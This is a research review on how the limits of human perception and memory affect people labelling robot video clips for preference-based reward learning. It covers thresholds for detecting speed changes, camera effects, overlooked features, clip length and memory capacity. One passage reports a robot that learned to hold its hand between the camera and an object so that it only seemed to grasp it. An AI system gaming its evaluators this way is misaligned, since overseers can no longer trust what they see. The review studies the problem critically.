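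These observers had practised, and they knew that one of the two patterns would change speed. In the studies that Lee and colleagues review, estimates range from a 25% to a threefold increase in speed, depending on the task.

Two speeds are easier to tell apart when a pause separates them. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment with moving dots in which observers could detect a 6% difference in speed between separate displays but needed a difference of about 30% when the speed changed partway through a single display. This may be because the visual system averages speed over a short time, which blurs the change. Researchers usually design these tests so that observers can't infer speed from distance or duration.

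Mueller and Timney also report a proposed explanation from neuroscience. The visual areas of the primate brain contain neurons that respond to particular speeds and directions, but don't appear to contain any that respond directly to acceleration. An observer would therefore have to judge acceleration by comparing the current speed with the speed a moment earlier.

Nakayama and Motoyoshi (2017), in *Sensitivity to Acceleration in the Human Early Visual System*, argue that people seem insensitive to acceleration partly because of how researchers had tested them. Earlier experiments often used a single moving object, which observers can follow with their attention while they compare its speed at different moments. This method favours slow changes in speed and can hide a separate sensitivity to fast ones.

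Nakayama and Motoyoshi showed four observers two drifting striped patterns and asked which one varied in speed. When the patterns were tall, observers could follow the stripes a long way, and they detected very slow variations as well as those that came twice a second. When the patterns were short and the stripes soon disappeared at the edge, observers were worse at detecting slow variations and best at about one variation per second. A letter-reading task that drew attention away from the tall patterns had a similar effect. In another test, people looked for one dot of varying speed among nine moving dots, and they did best when its speed varied two to four times a second. Each experiment had only four or five participants, but the results suggest that the visual system responds directly to fairly quick changes in speed.

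An arm that speeds up steadily from 0.50 to 0.60 metres per second during a clip may look as if it moves at a constant speed, because the change is 18% of its average speed, which is below even the lower estimates of the threshold. If one clip showed an arm moving at a constant 0.50 metres per second and the other showed an arm moving at a constant 0.60, a practised observer would easily see the difference. A labeller may therefore be able to tell which robot is faster without noticing that either one is accelerating.

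Having to divide attention makes this worse with some robots. A single gripper moving across a table is easy to follow, but a walking robot moves several limbs at once. A labeller comparing two such clips side by side is doing something more like searching for one dot among nine, so gradual changes would be especially hard to see.

### What this means for rewards on smoothness

Engineers often measure smoothness by acceleration or by jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. A reward function may penalize either. Human labels can't reproduce such a penalty closely, because people judge a movement's smoothness by eye, which gives different results from the formula.

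The mathematics is simple for an arm whose speed wavers regularly around an average v₀, by an amount A, f times a second:

speed = v₀ + A · sin(2πft)

If a robot's speed varies sinusoidally by A above and below its average, f times a second, its acceleration peaks at 2πf · A and its jerk at (2πf)² · A. Raising f from 2 to 8 while A stays the same therefore makes the peak jerk 16 times as large. But in Nakayama and Motoyoshi's search test, people found the dot less often when its speed varied 8 times a second than when it varied twice a second. A jerk penalty would be far larger for the faster variation, even though a labeller might be less likely to see it.

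If labellers can't see a difference in smoothness, they guess or call a tie, and their labels teach the reward model to score the jerky and smooth clips equally. The reward then doesn't discourage motion that wears out the robot's gears. Labels are better suited to visible shaking of a few cycles a second. An engineer who cares about faster vibration or gradual acceleration can measure it with the robot's sensors and add a penalty by hand.

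None of these thresholds carries over exactly to robot video. Small differences should be harder to detect for a labeller, who has to weigh speed, posture and success at once, than for a laboratory observer, who knows what to look for and sees nothing else on the screen. But robot clips last longer than most laboratory displays and contain more clues, such as a swinging load or a foot that lands late. The experiments are therefore a better guide to which differences are harder to see than to exactly how large a difference must be for people to see it.

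### How the drawing of the body matters

The clips used in computer animation studies are closer to robot clips because they show whole bodies in motion. In *Perception of Human Motion with Different Geometric Models* (Hodgins, O'Brien and Tumblin, 1998), students watched pairs of four-second clips of an animated human runner and said whether the two motions were the same or different. Each pair showed either two stick figures or two solid figures made of polygons. The researchers exaggerated the twist of the torso in one experiment and the swing of the arms in another, and in a third they added a wobble of up to 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees) to the waist, shoulders and neck. Each experiment had 24 or 26 participants.

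People detected all three changes better on the solid figure. Hodgins and colleagues measured sensitivity with a score that takes account of both correct detections and false alarms:

sensitivity = ½ · [ln(H / (1 − H)) − ln(F / (1 − F))]

H is the share of different pairs that a person correctly called different, and F is the share of identical pairs that the person wrongly called different. A score of 0 means guessing, and a score of 1 corresponds to 73% correct if the person doesn't favour either answer. The solid figure raised the average score by 0.43 for the torso, 0.41 for the arms and 0.74 for the wobble. A person who answered 62% of pairs correctly with the stick figure would get about 77% right with the solid one if their score rose by 0.74.

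Several participants were sure they had done better with the stick figure when they had done worse, so labellers' opinions are a poor way to choose a display. The researchers, who knew the animations well, got nearly every question right with both figures. Researchers who label their own robot's clips may likewise see differences that a newly hired labeller would miss.

How people judge a motion also depends on the kind of body making it. *Effect of Character Animacy and Preparatory Motion on Perceptual Magnitude of Errors* (Reitsma, Andrews and Pollard, 2008) found that people were more sensitive to some errors in leaps and other ballistic motion when the character looked more human. *Perceptual Evaluation of Motion Editing for Realistic Throwing Animations* (Vicovaro, Hoyet and colleagues, 2014) found that when a human threw a ball, observers were less tolerant of it leaving the hand too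 slowly than too fast. When a ramp launched the ball, they were less tolerant of it leaving too fast. People apparently judge a movement against what they expect from the body that makes it, so the same motion may not be equally acceptable from a humanoid and an industrial arm.

The direction of an error can also matter. In *Perceptual Metrics for Character Animation*, Reitsma and Pollard (2003) added errors to animated human jumps. People detected errors in horizontal speed more easily than errors in vertical speed, and added accelerations more easily than added decelerations. But Mueller and Timney found no difference between acceleration and deceleration in the dot experiments. This mismatch is one reason not to apply thresholds measured with dots directly to moving bodies.

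### Camera and frame rate

A camera's position determines how much of a robot's movement is visible on screen. Lee and colleagues report that people compare sideways speeds best between about 4 and 64 degrees per second. Below 2 degrees per second, the Weber fraction (the smallest difference people can reliably detect, as a percentage of the speed) rises to 8 or 9%, and at 0.5 degrees per second it is nearly 18%.

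On-screen speed in an ordinary robot video can easily fall below the range in which people judge speed best. For example, a viewer might sit 60 centimetres from a video window that is 20 centimetres wide and shows 2 metres of the scene. An arm moving sideways at 0.50 metres per second then crosses the screen at 5 centimetres per second, or about 4.8 degrees per second. Halving the window's width to fit a second clip lowers this to 2.4 degrees per second. If the arm also moves at 60 degrees to the plane of the picture, the on-screen speed halves again, to 1.2 degrees per second. The difference between 0.50 and 0.52 metres per second would then be well below the threshold even for practised observers.

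When an object moves towards the camera at a steady speed, its image grows faster and faster. If the image grows at a steady rate, the object is slowing down. Lee and colleagues found that nine people had similar thresholds for detecting a sudden change of speed in both cases, and suggest that people may not have used the acceleration in the image. If so, a labeller may not notice a gripper braking as it nears the camera. People did worse when the display gave each eye a different view, as real depth does, but this doesn't apply to ordinary flat video.

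The camera can also change how smooth a movement looks. Hodgins and colleagues noticed informally that their runner looked jerky when the camera matched every small acceleration of the body, and more natural when the camera moved at a constant speed. They also thought that shadows and a textured floor help viewers see how the feet move relative to the ground. A comparison of two robots is therefore fair only if both clips use the same camera settings and scenery.

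Frame rate also limits what people can see in a video. Video at 30 frames per second can't correctly show a vibration faster than 15 cycles a second. If a joint vibrates 31 times a second, each frame shows it slightly further along in its cycle, so in a sharp video the labeller sees a slow sway of one cycle a second that the robot never made. With longer exposures, the vibration may appear only as a blur.

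### Watching a robot live

A person who stands next to a robot can hear its motors and look at it from several sides. *Unconscious and Intentional Human Motion Cues for Expressive Robot-Arm Motion Design* (Tashiro, Yonezawa and Yamazoe, 2025) compared live viewing with video. Ten people watched a small robot arm move a board-game piece, first live and then in recordings. The arm always followed the same path, but the researchers changed its speed or the length of its pauses. When people watched live, a longer pause before lifting made the arm seem more intelligent, and a faster withdrawal made it seem more alive. Neither effect was statistically significant on video.

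Tashiro and colleagues conclude that physical presence strengthens the impression, but the evidence is weak. They compared six altered movements with a standard one on seven ratings, which makes 42 comparisons for each way of viewing. At the usual 5% level, about two of the 42 would be significant by chance. They found two significant differences live and one on video. The study also measured impressions of the robot and did not test whether people could see the differences in timing. The result justifies comparing live and recorded judgments in a larger experiment, but it doesn't yet show that video makes labels worse.

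### What no video shows

Some quantities, such as joint torque and contact force, don't appear in a video at all. An arm holding a 2-kilogram weight still, half a metre from its shoulder joint, needs about 10 newton-metres of torque for the weight alone. If the weight is inside a closed box, the clip looks the same as one with an empty box. Similarly, a steel cup keeps its shape whether a gripper squeezes it with 5 newtons or 50.

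People can partly infer forces from how a human body moves. Yokosaka, Ujitoko and Kawabe (2024), in *Computational account for the naturalness perception of others' jumping motion*, cite experiments in which observers estimated the weight of a box from the lifter's posture and the box's acceleration. In their own experiment, 32 people rated human jumps, shown as moving dots, whose height and duration the researchers had changed. Jumps tended to look more natural when the relation between height and duration matched Earth's gravity, even if the original jumper had never jumped that high. But Yokosaka and colleagues cite another study in which people had difficulty noticing altered angular momentum, the amount of spin in a body, in acrobatics. Such inferences may be wrong for a robot, because a strong motor can lift a heavy box without leaning or straining as a person would.

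Leaving torque penalties out of a benchmark, as Christiano and colleagues did, makes the comparison with human labels fairer but doesn't protect a real robot, whose motors can overheat. In their method, labellers watch video, but the reward model receives the robot's sensor values and actions, and in many simulators the actions set the torques directly. If labellers prefer fast clips and fast clips usually involve large torques, the reward model may learn to reward torque itself, even though no labeller asked for that.

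Video from a single camera shows depth only in part, because the camera records the direction of each point but not its distance. A gripper in front of a cup can cover the same part of the picture whether it touches the cup or stops 10 centimetres short. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that learned to place its hand between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to grasp the object. The researchers addressed the problem by adding thick white lines that helped people judge depth. Asking more people to label the original video would probably not have helped, since they would all have seen the same apparent grasp. A second camera at the side, or a touch sensor in the gripper, could have shown that the hand was empty.

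## Which features labellers notice and which they miss

Labellers can miss things that are easy to see, because the grippers, objects and joints in a pair of clips may all move at once for a few seconds, and nobody can watch everything. Many people also only work out what they want from a robot as they watch it, so the things they happen to watch affect the criteria they judge by.

### How labellers settle on criteria

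Before building FARPLS, a program that helps people label clips, Lyu and colleagues studied how people compare clips without help. Twelve people, most of whom knew little about robotics, each compared 36 pairs of clips of a simulated arm moving a can from a table to a bin. They then watched a recording of their screen and explained their choices. Everyone put either safety or efficiency first. Safety meant avoiding collisions, hard contact and narrow gaps, and efficiency meant saving time, distance and power. Six people also mentioned smoothness, and five mentioned the angle of the can.

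Eight of the twelve participants knew too little about the robot to settle on criteria that would cover every new pair of motions. Many could not tell whether a path was long because they did not know how much path lengths varied. One participant considered knocking a can over serious because he thought the robot would probably be unable to pick it up again. He changed how much collisions counted after seeing the robot push a can over and still grasp it. Another participant did not notice a minor collision between the can and the table, a mistake that even labellers who care about safety can make.

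People notice some features without prompting. In *Expressive Robot Motion Timing*, Zhou, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2018) asked 61 people online to describe a robot arm carrying a cup. The arm always followed the same path, but with 20 different timings. Apart from "slow" and "fast", people mostly used words such as smooth, jerky, careful and hesitant. In a second experiment, 40 people rated the arm as less competent, less confident and less natural when it paused on the way. Both versions took the same time, because the arm with the pause moved faster the rest of the way. A reward for finishing quickly would score them equally, but a labeller would probably prefer the one without the pause.

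People also tend to watch the delicate parts of a task. *Attune* (2026) tracked the gaze of people monitoring more than one robot. They looked over at another robot most reliably when it was doing precise manipulation, although their habits differed. They were also talking about what they saw, which may have affected where they looked. Somebody comparing two clips may likewise watch both grasps closely and miss what the arms do in between.

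### What people overlook

In a larger experiment by Lyu and colleagues, 21 people each compared 105 pairs of clips using ordinary side-by-side videos. Every clip showed a successful run, so the participants had to judge how well the robot moved the can. Afterwards, the researchers explained 11 features and asked which ones the participants had noticed.

| Feature | People who overlooked it, out of 21 |
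|---|---|
| Collisions | 0 |
| Distance from the table and its edges | 2 |
| Smoothness of the path | 2 |
| Path length | 6 |
| Time taken | 6 |
| Speed | 7 |
| Smoothness of speed | 7 |
| Where the gripper held the can | 7 |
| Angle between gripper and can | 8 |
| Contact force | 14 |
| Power use | 18 |

More people overlooked uneven speed than an uneven path, which fits laboratory evidence that people are poor at seeing changes in speed. But about a third also overlooked speed itself, which is much easier to see. They had probably found other criteria that were enough to decide most pairs.

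These answers are only a rough guide to what people saw. All 21 thought about collisions, but they may have missed some. Seven said they had noticed contact force, which the videos did not show. They may have guessed it from the movement, or claimed to have noticed it only after hearing the explanation.

People may not notice a difference between robot motions until someone tells them where to look. In *A Joint Motion Model for Human-Like Robot-Human Handover*, Rasch, Wachsmuth and König (2018) had real robots hold out an object to people standing half a metre away. The robots either turned each joint directly from its starting angle to its final angle or imitated a human handover, in which the elbow first draws the object towards the body and then extends.

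Fifteen people watched both movements on a humanoid robot and on an industrial arm, without knowing what the study was about. On the humanoid, ten saw no difference and two saw only a minor one. The researchers then asked them to note the differences in the arm and joints, such as the shoulder or elbow, and to decide which movement looked more human. After watching again, 14 of the 15 reported clear differences, and their average rating of the difference rose from 1.6 to 4.0 on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (strong). On the industrial arm, whose joints made the difference much larger, the average was 4.3 both times.

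Asking people to note differences implies that there are some, so they may have reported what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. Rasch and colleagues checked this with ten other people, who got the same instructions but saw the same movement every time. Their average rating for the humanoid went from 1.3 to 1.1, so the instructions did not make people invent differences.

The instructions could still have made people describe a faint difference as a strong one. People might also have noticed the difference on a second viewing without any hint. To rule this out, the study would have needed a group that watched both movements again without new instructions. But people probably did see a real difference. After the second viewing, 13 of the 15 chose the imitation of a human handover as the more human movement on the humanoid, and one chose the other, though the instructions did not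 say which movement was which.

### Marking the important moments

FARPLS is meant to help labellers notice more. It has buttons that replay collisions, the moments when the robot picks up and releases the can, and the points where the can is highest or closest to the edge of the table. For each clip, a chart shows the feature that is furthest from the average, such as an unusually long path. The program starts with pairs of clips that differ a lot, so labellers quickly learn what the robot can do. After about every ten pairs, it repeats an earlier one. If the labeller gives the same answer, a message praises their care; otherwise it suggests a break.

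Another 21 people labelled 105 pairs each with this program. Their retest consistency was 0.89, compared with 0.79 for the group with ordinary videos. If independent slips caused all the inconsistency, the error rate was about 6% with the program and 12% with ordinary videos. But the group with the program took 39% longer, averaging 1,877 seconds compared with 1,350.

In the time the FARPLS group took to give 100 labels, people with ordinary videos could give about 139. If labellers made only independent mistakes, the 139 labels would contain about as much information as the 100, despite their higher error rate. FARPLS is therefore clearly worth the extra time only if it also corrects mistakes that many labellers share, which more labels would not cancel out.

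The experiment by Lyu and colleagues measured retest consistency, which is whether people give the same answer when they see a pair again. Someone with a fixed bias, such as always choosing the shorter path on the chart, could still be consistent. The charts may also have helped people recognise repeated pairs, and the messages gave them a reason to remember their earlier answers. The program selected which of the 435 possible pairs each person saw, so the repeated pairs may have been easier. The study did not test the parts of the program separately or train a reward model on the labels.

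Labellers could hardly tell how much they were missing. Those with ordinary videos rated their confidence at 4.81 out of 7 on average, and those with FARPLS at 5.29, a difference that was not statistically significant. Asked whether they might have overlooked important details, both groups answered about 4 out of 7. The experiment had too few people to rule out a modest effect on confidence. But the ordinary-video group felt nearly as sure of its labels despite being less consistent, so confidence is a poor basis for deciding which labels to trust.

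### A collision that only some labellers see

The Bradley-Terry model normally assumes that labellers take every feature of a clip into account. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, change this by giving each feature an attention weight β. For two clips A and B, their formula amounts to

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ β · w · [f(A) − f(B)]))

The sum covers all the features. For each feature, f(A) and f(B) are the amounts of it in clips A and B, w is how much the labeller values it, and β is how much they attend to it. If β is 0, the feature has no effect on the labeller's choice.

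Suppose that in clip A an arm moves a can in 4 seconds but brushes against another can, while in clip B it takes 6 seconds and touches nothing. Two labellers have the same reward function, which subtracts 0.5 points for each second and 2 points for a collision. Clip A's return is −4 and clip B's is −3. The labeller who sees the collision has a 27% chance of preferring A, while the one who misses it judges A as if its return were −2 and has a 73% chance of preferring it.

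If half the labellers see the collision, A and B will each win half the time. A program that assumes every labeller saw everything, and has already learned the cost of time from other pairs, will estimate that a collision costs 1 point instead of 2. If only a fifth of labellers see it, the estimate falls to about 0.4. The robot would then accept a collision to save just under a second, although the labellers would want that only if it saved more than four seconds. Collecting more labels would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

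Replaying the collision, as FARPLS does, should correct this error. But some people will see the collision and still choose clip A. One of Lyu and colleagues' participants noted that some collisions are harmless while others cause severe damage, and suggested that the program show how serious each one was. The same label, A, can come from a labeller who missed the collision or from one who decided that it did not matter.

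### When a clumsy look should count

Mistakes are harder to define when people judge a robot by how it looks. In *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025), five volunteers compared clips of a simulated arm opening a window. The reference reward depended on how close the gripper was to the handle and how close the handle was to its target position. The researchers displayed each clip's return above it to help with close decisions. They report that in some comparisons most labellers preferred the clip with the lower return, because a clip that scores well can still look clumsy or indirect. They do not say how often this happened.

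One way to tell a mistake from a preference is to show labellers what they may have missed and ask again. If they change their answer, the first one was probably a mistake. The volunteers in this study could already see the returns, so they knew when they were choosing the lower-scoring clip. If the returns influenced them at all, it was probably towards the higher-scoring clip. But labellers can't tell from the return alone what the robot did to earn it. They might change their minds on learning, for instance, that an awkward reach brought the gripper to the handle sooner.

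How much the look of a motion matters also depends on where the robot will work. Next to people, it matters in itself. In the handover study, people felt safer with the industrial arm when it imitated a human handover, rating its safety 3.8 on average instead of 3.3. There was no clear difference for the humanoid. In a closed factory cell, where nobody is watching, looking clumsy matters only if it is a sign of a problem such as wear or a likely failure.

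Labellers may reasonably judge a movement by how it looks, because a clip often ends before the outcome is clear. Cao and colleagues used clips of 50 time steps from runs of 500, so labellers had to guess whether a movement would achieve anything. But appearances can mislead them. Zhou and colleagues found that people thought an arm was less competent when it paused, even though it finished at the same time. Penalising the pause is a mistake if the engineer only wants a cup to arrive on time, but it is justified if the robot is handing the cup to someone, who may wonder whether it has stopped working.

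### Asking for reasons as well as choices

One way to find out why people chose a clip is to ask them. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) proposed also asking which feature mattered most, and researchers have recently returned to the idea. For example, *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) presents a method that learns from both comparisons and users' explanations.

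Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a simulated robot driving around obstacles to a goal. People chose the better route in each of 350 pairs and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". A reward model learned to predict both the choices and the reasons. The researchers then trained the robot on a hand-written task reward plus 0.1 or 0.2 times the learned reward.

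The researchers also tried regularisation, which needs no extra answers from people. It makes the reward model less likely to give very large rewards or to change them abruptly from one moment to the next. Three people who did not know how each robot had learned then compared the resulting routes. The table shows how often the robot reached its goal without a collision and how often these raters preferred its route.

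| What the reward model learned from | Success at 0.1 | Success at 0.2 | Raters' preference at 0.1 | Raters' preference at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 66.7% | 65.0% | 33.1% | 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 73.3% | 68.3% | 65.4% | 66.6% |
| Choices, with regularisation | 75.0% | 81.7% | 68.3% | 81.8% |
| Choices and reasons, with regularisation | 78.3% | 73.3% | 67.2% | 80.0% |

Learning from reasons as well as choices clearly worked better than learning from choices alone. But regularisation without reasons worked at least as well, so much of the benefit may have come from a steadier reward rather than from knowing why people chose a route. Raters liked the routes from the two methods combined about as much as those from regularisation alone. The combination's success rate was slightly higher at 0.1 and lower at 0.2. It kept the robot furthest from obstacles, but the differences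 were small and the tests covered only four layouts. Nayak and colleagues conclude that regularisation is a strong alternative.

Labellers can also only give reasons they are aware of. Someone who misses the collision in clip A will choose that clip and tick "faster", an honest answer that does not reveal the mistake.

Some methods could make this mistake worse. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) assumes that if people name the features that decided a choice, the others did not matter. The method then creates extra training pairs by swapping the values of the other features between the clips and keeping the labeller's answer. Suppose the robot has a collision in clip A, but a labeller chooses A because it is faster. The method could add a pair in which the collision is in clip B and A is still labelled better. The two pairs would teach the reward model that collisions do not matter, which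 is correct if the labeller saw the collision and did not care, but wrong if they missed it.

The same problem arises when a program infers what matters to people from their behaviour. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (Dennler, 2025), 25 people designed signals for a small robot called Kuri, and a program learned which features mattered from the behaviours they chose to explore. The method assumes that people ignore what is irrelevant to them, but they may also ignore a behaviour because they have not realised that it could matter.

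The reasons labellers give may be more useful for finding out what they have missed. If two routes pass an obstacle at very different distances and no labeller mentions it, an engineer can point out the difference and ask again.

### Telling labellers what to watch

A program can also direct people's attention before they answer. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a message told people which feature a real robot arm had not learned properly, and they then demonstrated the task again. Merker and colleagues apply this idea to comparisons. Their program identifies the features people neglected in their demonstrations, picks pairs of clips that differ in them and asks labellers to focus on those features.

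The researchers tested the method with 12 people, who compared clips of a simulated arm carrying a mug of coffee. Everyone had the same four goals, which were to keep the mug upright, close to the table, away from a laptop and away from a person. The study tested the message alone, the program's way of choosing pairs alone, and the two together. After ten questions, each alone had improved the learned reward, and the two together improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects. The message also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the workload people reported.

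Because the researchers had set the goals, the study shows that directing attention helps people apply criteria they already have, but not that it helps them discover what they want. Some participants felt restricted. One was unsure how much weight to give the named feature compared with the others, and another preferred to balance the features without guidance. When participants ranked the versions at the end, no version was a clear favourite.

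Merker and colleagues showed why that balance matters by simulating a labeller that considered only the features named in the message, with β set to 0 for all the others. When only one feature was unclear, the learned reward improved over the first few questions and then got worse, because the answers contained no information about how to weigh that feature against the rest. Similarly, a labeller who watches only for collisions will choose the clip without a collision even if the other is a minute faster. The program will learn that collisions are bad, but not how much time the robot should spend avoiding them.

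## Clip length and memory for movement

Clip length also affects what a labeller notices. If a clip ends just as a walking robot tips forward, the labeller has to guess whether it will fall or catch itself, when one more second of video would show which. But a longer clip takes longer to watch and leaves more to remember. It is also more likely to contain both good and bad moments, which the labeller has to weigh against each other. The labeller still gives only one answer, which the reward model has to spread over more moments.

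### What a longer clip is worth

Christiano and colleagues found that people's comparisons of longer clips were much more useful per clip but much less useful per frame of video, though they gave no figures. In a separate test on simulated robots, they used a program to label single moments instead of clips, and the robots learned much less from the same number of labels. A program can score one moment as easily as a whole clip, so the robots learned less because each label covered less behaviour.

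Very short clips are also hard to judge because people need time to work out what they are looking at. Christiano and colleagues noticed that this took up much of the answer time for short clips, while for longer clips answer time grew roughly linearly with length. They tried to use the shortest clips for which the linear relationship held, and settled on 1.5 seconds for the simulated robots and 1.7 seconds for the Atari games.

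An invented example illustrates why this rule makes sense. Suppose a labeller takes 3 seconds to judge a pair of clips that last a second or less, and 3 seconds per second of clip for longer ones. Suppose also that quadrupling the clip length doubles the value of an answer. In one minute, the labeller can judge 20 pairs of half-second clips, 20 pairs of one-second clips or 5 pairs of four-second clips. If an answer about one-second clips is worth 1 point, the minute yields about 14, 20 and 10 points respectively. One-second clips yield the most because shorter clips take just as long to judge, and longer clips increase the judging time more than the value of the answer.

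Comparing whole runs takes even longer. Christiano and colleagues, who used short clips, collected about 100 times as many comparisons as earlier projects that used whole runs, in less than ten times the human time. Their tasks were also harder, so this is only a rough indication of how much time short clips save.

A clip can also be too short to judge. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, had eight people rate clips of simulated robots, one clip at a time. For the one-legged Hopper, they found that 50 simulation steps were too few to assess its behaviour, so they allowed up to 200. They avoided much longer clips because reward-learning methods tend to have more trouble with them. Under the raters' instructions, a single hop was better than standing briefly and falling, and several hops in a row were best, so a clip had to be long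 enough to show more than one hop. For Reacher, a simulated arm that moves its tip to a target, 50 steps were enough because they made up a whole run.

The number of steps in a clip means little unless researchers also report how long the clip lasts on screen. Clips in the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues had 15 to 60 steps, depending on the task. In the standard Hopper simulation, a step lasts only 0.008 seconds, so at normal speed 50 steps take 0.4 seconds and 200 steps take 1.6 seconds, which is almost the length chosen for those experiments.

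Researchers can easily miss this problem when a program supplies the labels, because the program reads the reward of each step and does not have to interpret the robot's motion. Kharyal and colleagues used 50-step clips in the experiments where a program rated clips while the robot was still training. Those experiments involved other robots, on which 50 steps may last longer, but a program could have rated the clips however brief they were.

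Labellers can get some of the missing context before they see any clips. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to play each Atari game for five minutes before labelling, because it is often hard to tell from a short clip what a game is about. Even so, the program trained on human labels never got past the first level of Q*bert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. For robots, showing each labeller one or two complete runs at the start might serve the same purpose and would take much less time than lengthening every clip.

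### How many movements people can remember

To compare two clips, a labeller has to remember what happened in them. This relies on working memory, which stores information briefly, and psychologists have measured how many body movements it can hold.

Li, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *How are patterned movements stored in working memory?*, showed 48 young men between two and five movements at the same time, each in its own place on the screen. The display lasted two seconds for each movement it contained. After a blank second, one movement appeared, and the men said whether it had been among those they had just seen. They repeated two digits aloud throughout, which made it hard to remember the movements by naming them. The researchers estimated capacity with a standard formula:

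capacity = number of movements shown × (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is how often people recognised a new movement as new, and the false-alarm rate is how often they wrongly called an old one new. Guessing raises both rates equally, so subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate removes its effect. For example, someone who sees five movements and has a hit rate of 85% and a false-alarm rate of 17% has a capacity of 5 × (0.85 − 0.17) = 3.4 movements.

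Li and colleagues conclude that people can hold three or four movements in memory. With five on the screen, people remembered an estimated 3.9 movements when the figures were made of moving dots, 3.6 when they were animated and 3.4 when they were filmed people. The dots probably did better because of the actions they showed, not because they were simpler to see. They showed everyday actions such as drinking and jumping, while the films and animations showed gymnastic exercises, which are harder to name. An untrained robot's flailing is even harder to name, so labellers may remember less of it.

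*Working Memory Capacity of Biological Motion's Basic Unit* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) reports lower memory capacity for movements that were deliberately hard to name. An animated figure bent or turned a single joint of its right arm in one of 30 ways. When the display lasted two seconds per movement, the 87 students included in the analysis could remember between 2.6 and 3.0 movements, depending on the joint. When it lasted two seconds in total, they could remember only about two. The extra time made no difference with one or two movements, but with five it raised the estimate by 1.3 movements. In a later experiment, people remembered fewer movements when the movements were more complex.

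Labellers must also remember where each movement happened so that they know which robot stumbled. Li and colleagues tested a related question and found that memory for locations competes with memory for movements. The capacity estimate was 1.48 when 31 people had to remember two movements, and 1.29 when they also had to remember two locations on a grid. Remembering colours or shapes instead of locations did not reduce memory for movements. The locations were unrelated to the movements, so the experiment did not measure how well people remember which movement happened where. Li and colleagues also cite an earlier study with dot figures that found no such competition. They suggest the results differed because their own movements were more complex and their location task was harder.

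The labeller's mood may also affect their memory for movement. Qiu, Shui and colleagues (2016), in *The Influence of Affective States on Working Memory Capacity of Biological Movements*, found that people could hold fewer movements in working memory after the researchers induced a bad mood. A good mood made no difference compared with a neutral one.

All these experiments used human movements, and nobody appears to have repeated them with robots. People have watched human bodies all their lives, so three or four movements is more likely an overestimate than an underestimate for an unfamiliar machine. Participants also only had to say whether a movement was the same or different, which is easier than remembering how smooth it was.

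### Side by side or one after the other

If two clips play side by side, the labeller can compare them directly but has to divide attention between them. The results of Wang and colleagues suggest that people can manage two simple movements in two seconds, but not more. Two grippers closing on two cups should therefore be easy to follow. Two four-legged robots may be harder because they have eight moving legs between them, although each robot's regular gait may look like one movement rather than four.

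If the clips play one after the other, each gets the labeller's full attention, but the labeller has to remember the first while watching the second. In the memory experiments, people had only a blank interval of one second before the test. A second clip of similar movements probably makes the first harder to remember than a blank interval does.

Both layouts become harder with longer clips. A clip of a robot arm reaching for a can, gripping it, lifting it, carrying it and letting go contains five movements, so a pair contains ten. Labellers can't hold all ten in memory at once, but they can judge as they watch and remember only a verdict such as "the left one hit the table". This works well if they know beforehand what to look for, but many of Lyu and colleagues' participants settled on their criteria while labelling. Someone who decides at the end of a clip that the grip was important may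 no longer remember it.

Replaying the clips helps with all of this but takes time. Rating clips one at a time, as in Kharyal and colleagues' study, removes the need to remember a second clip, but the rater must keep the meaning of each score consistent. Their eight raters each used between 4 and 12 different scores. No study of robot clips appears to have compared the two layouts with the same clips and labellers. The memory evidence suggests that layout matters little for clips of a second or two, and that a replay button matters more than layout for longer ones.

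### How people add up the moments of a clip

The Bradley-Terry formula adds up the rewards in a clip, with equal weight on every moment. Christiano and colleagues point out that this treats the labeller as indifferent to when things happen in the clip.

When people look back on an experience, they seem to give little weight to how long it lasted. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Daniel Kahneman and colleagues had people hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the same people did this for 60 seconds and then for 30 more while the water warmed slightly. Most chose to repeat the longer trial, although it involved more pain in total. In *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes* (1993), Barbara Fredrickson and Kahneman found that people's overall ratings of pleasant and unpleasant films depended mostly on the most intense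 moment and the end, and hardly at all on the film's length.

Judging a robot is different from remembering pain, and viewers have little time to forget the beginning of a two-second clip. No one seems to have directly tested these effects on robot clips. The two clips in a pair are usually equally long, so if the effects do occur, neglect of duration would matter more for events within each clip than for the clips as a whole. Viewers might prefer a robot that drags one foot throughout to one that walks well but stumbles badly once, even if the dragging does more harm in total.

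*B-Pref*, the benchmark with synthetic labellers, includes a "myopic" one that gives more weight to the end. It adds up a clip's rewards as

r(last) + k · r(second to last) + k² · r(third to last) + …

where k is a number below 1. If k is 0.9, the last 10 steps of a 50-step clip carry 65% of the total weight, and the first 25 steps carry only 7%. This imitates the effect of the end but not that of the peak, since a terrible moment early in the clip still counts for almost nothing.

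The two biases would probably affect the learned reward differently. If a program cuts clips at random from longer recordings, a movement will sometimes come at the start of a clip and sometimes at the end. Extra weight on the end would then make individual labels less predictable without consistently favouring one kind of movement. A bias towards peaks would not average out, because a dramatic stumble stands out wherever it comes in the clip. The reward model would therefore penalise stumbles too much and long, mild faults too little.

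The end effect also stops averaging out when what happens in a clip determines where it ends. In the Hopper study by Kharyal and colleagues, many clips ended early because the robot had fallen. A labeller who gives most weight to the end would judge those clips almost entirely by the fall, however well the robot had hopped before it.

Giving weight to the end may also be sensible. In *SP3O*, Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) describe two clips in which a robot is equally far from its goal on average, but approaches it in one and moves away in the other. A person would prefer the first because the robot is likely to do better after the clip ends. In the grid-world experiment in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, people gave nearly twice as much weight to how promising the final position was as to how promising the starting position was. They could have been predicting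 what would happen next, remembering the start less well, or both.

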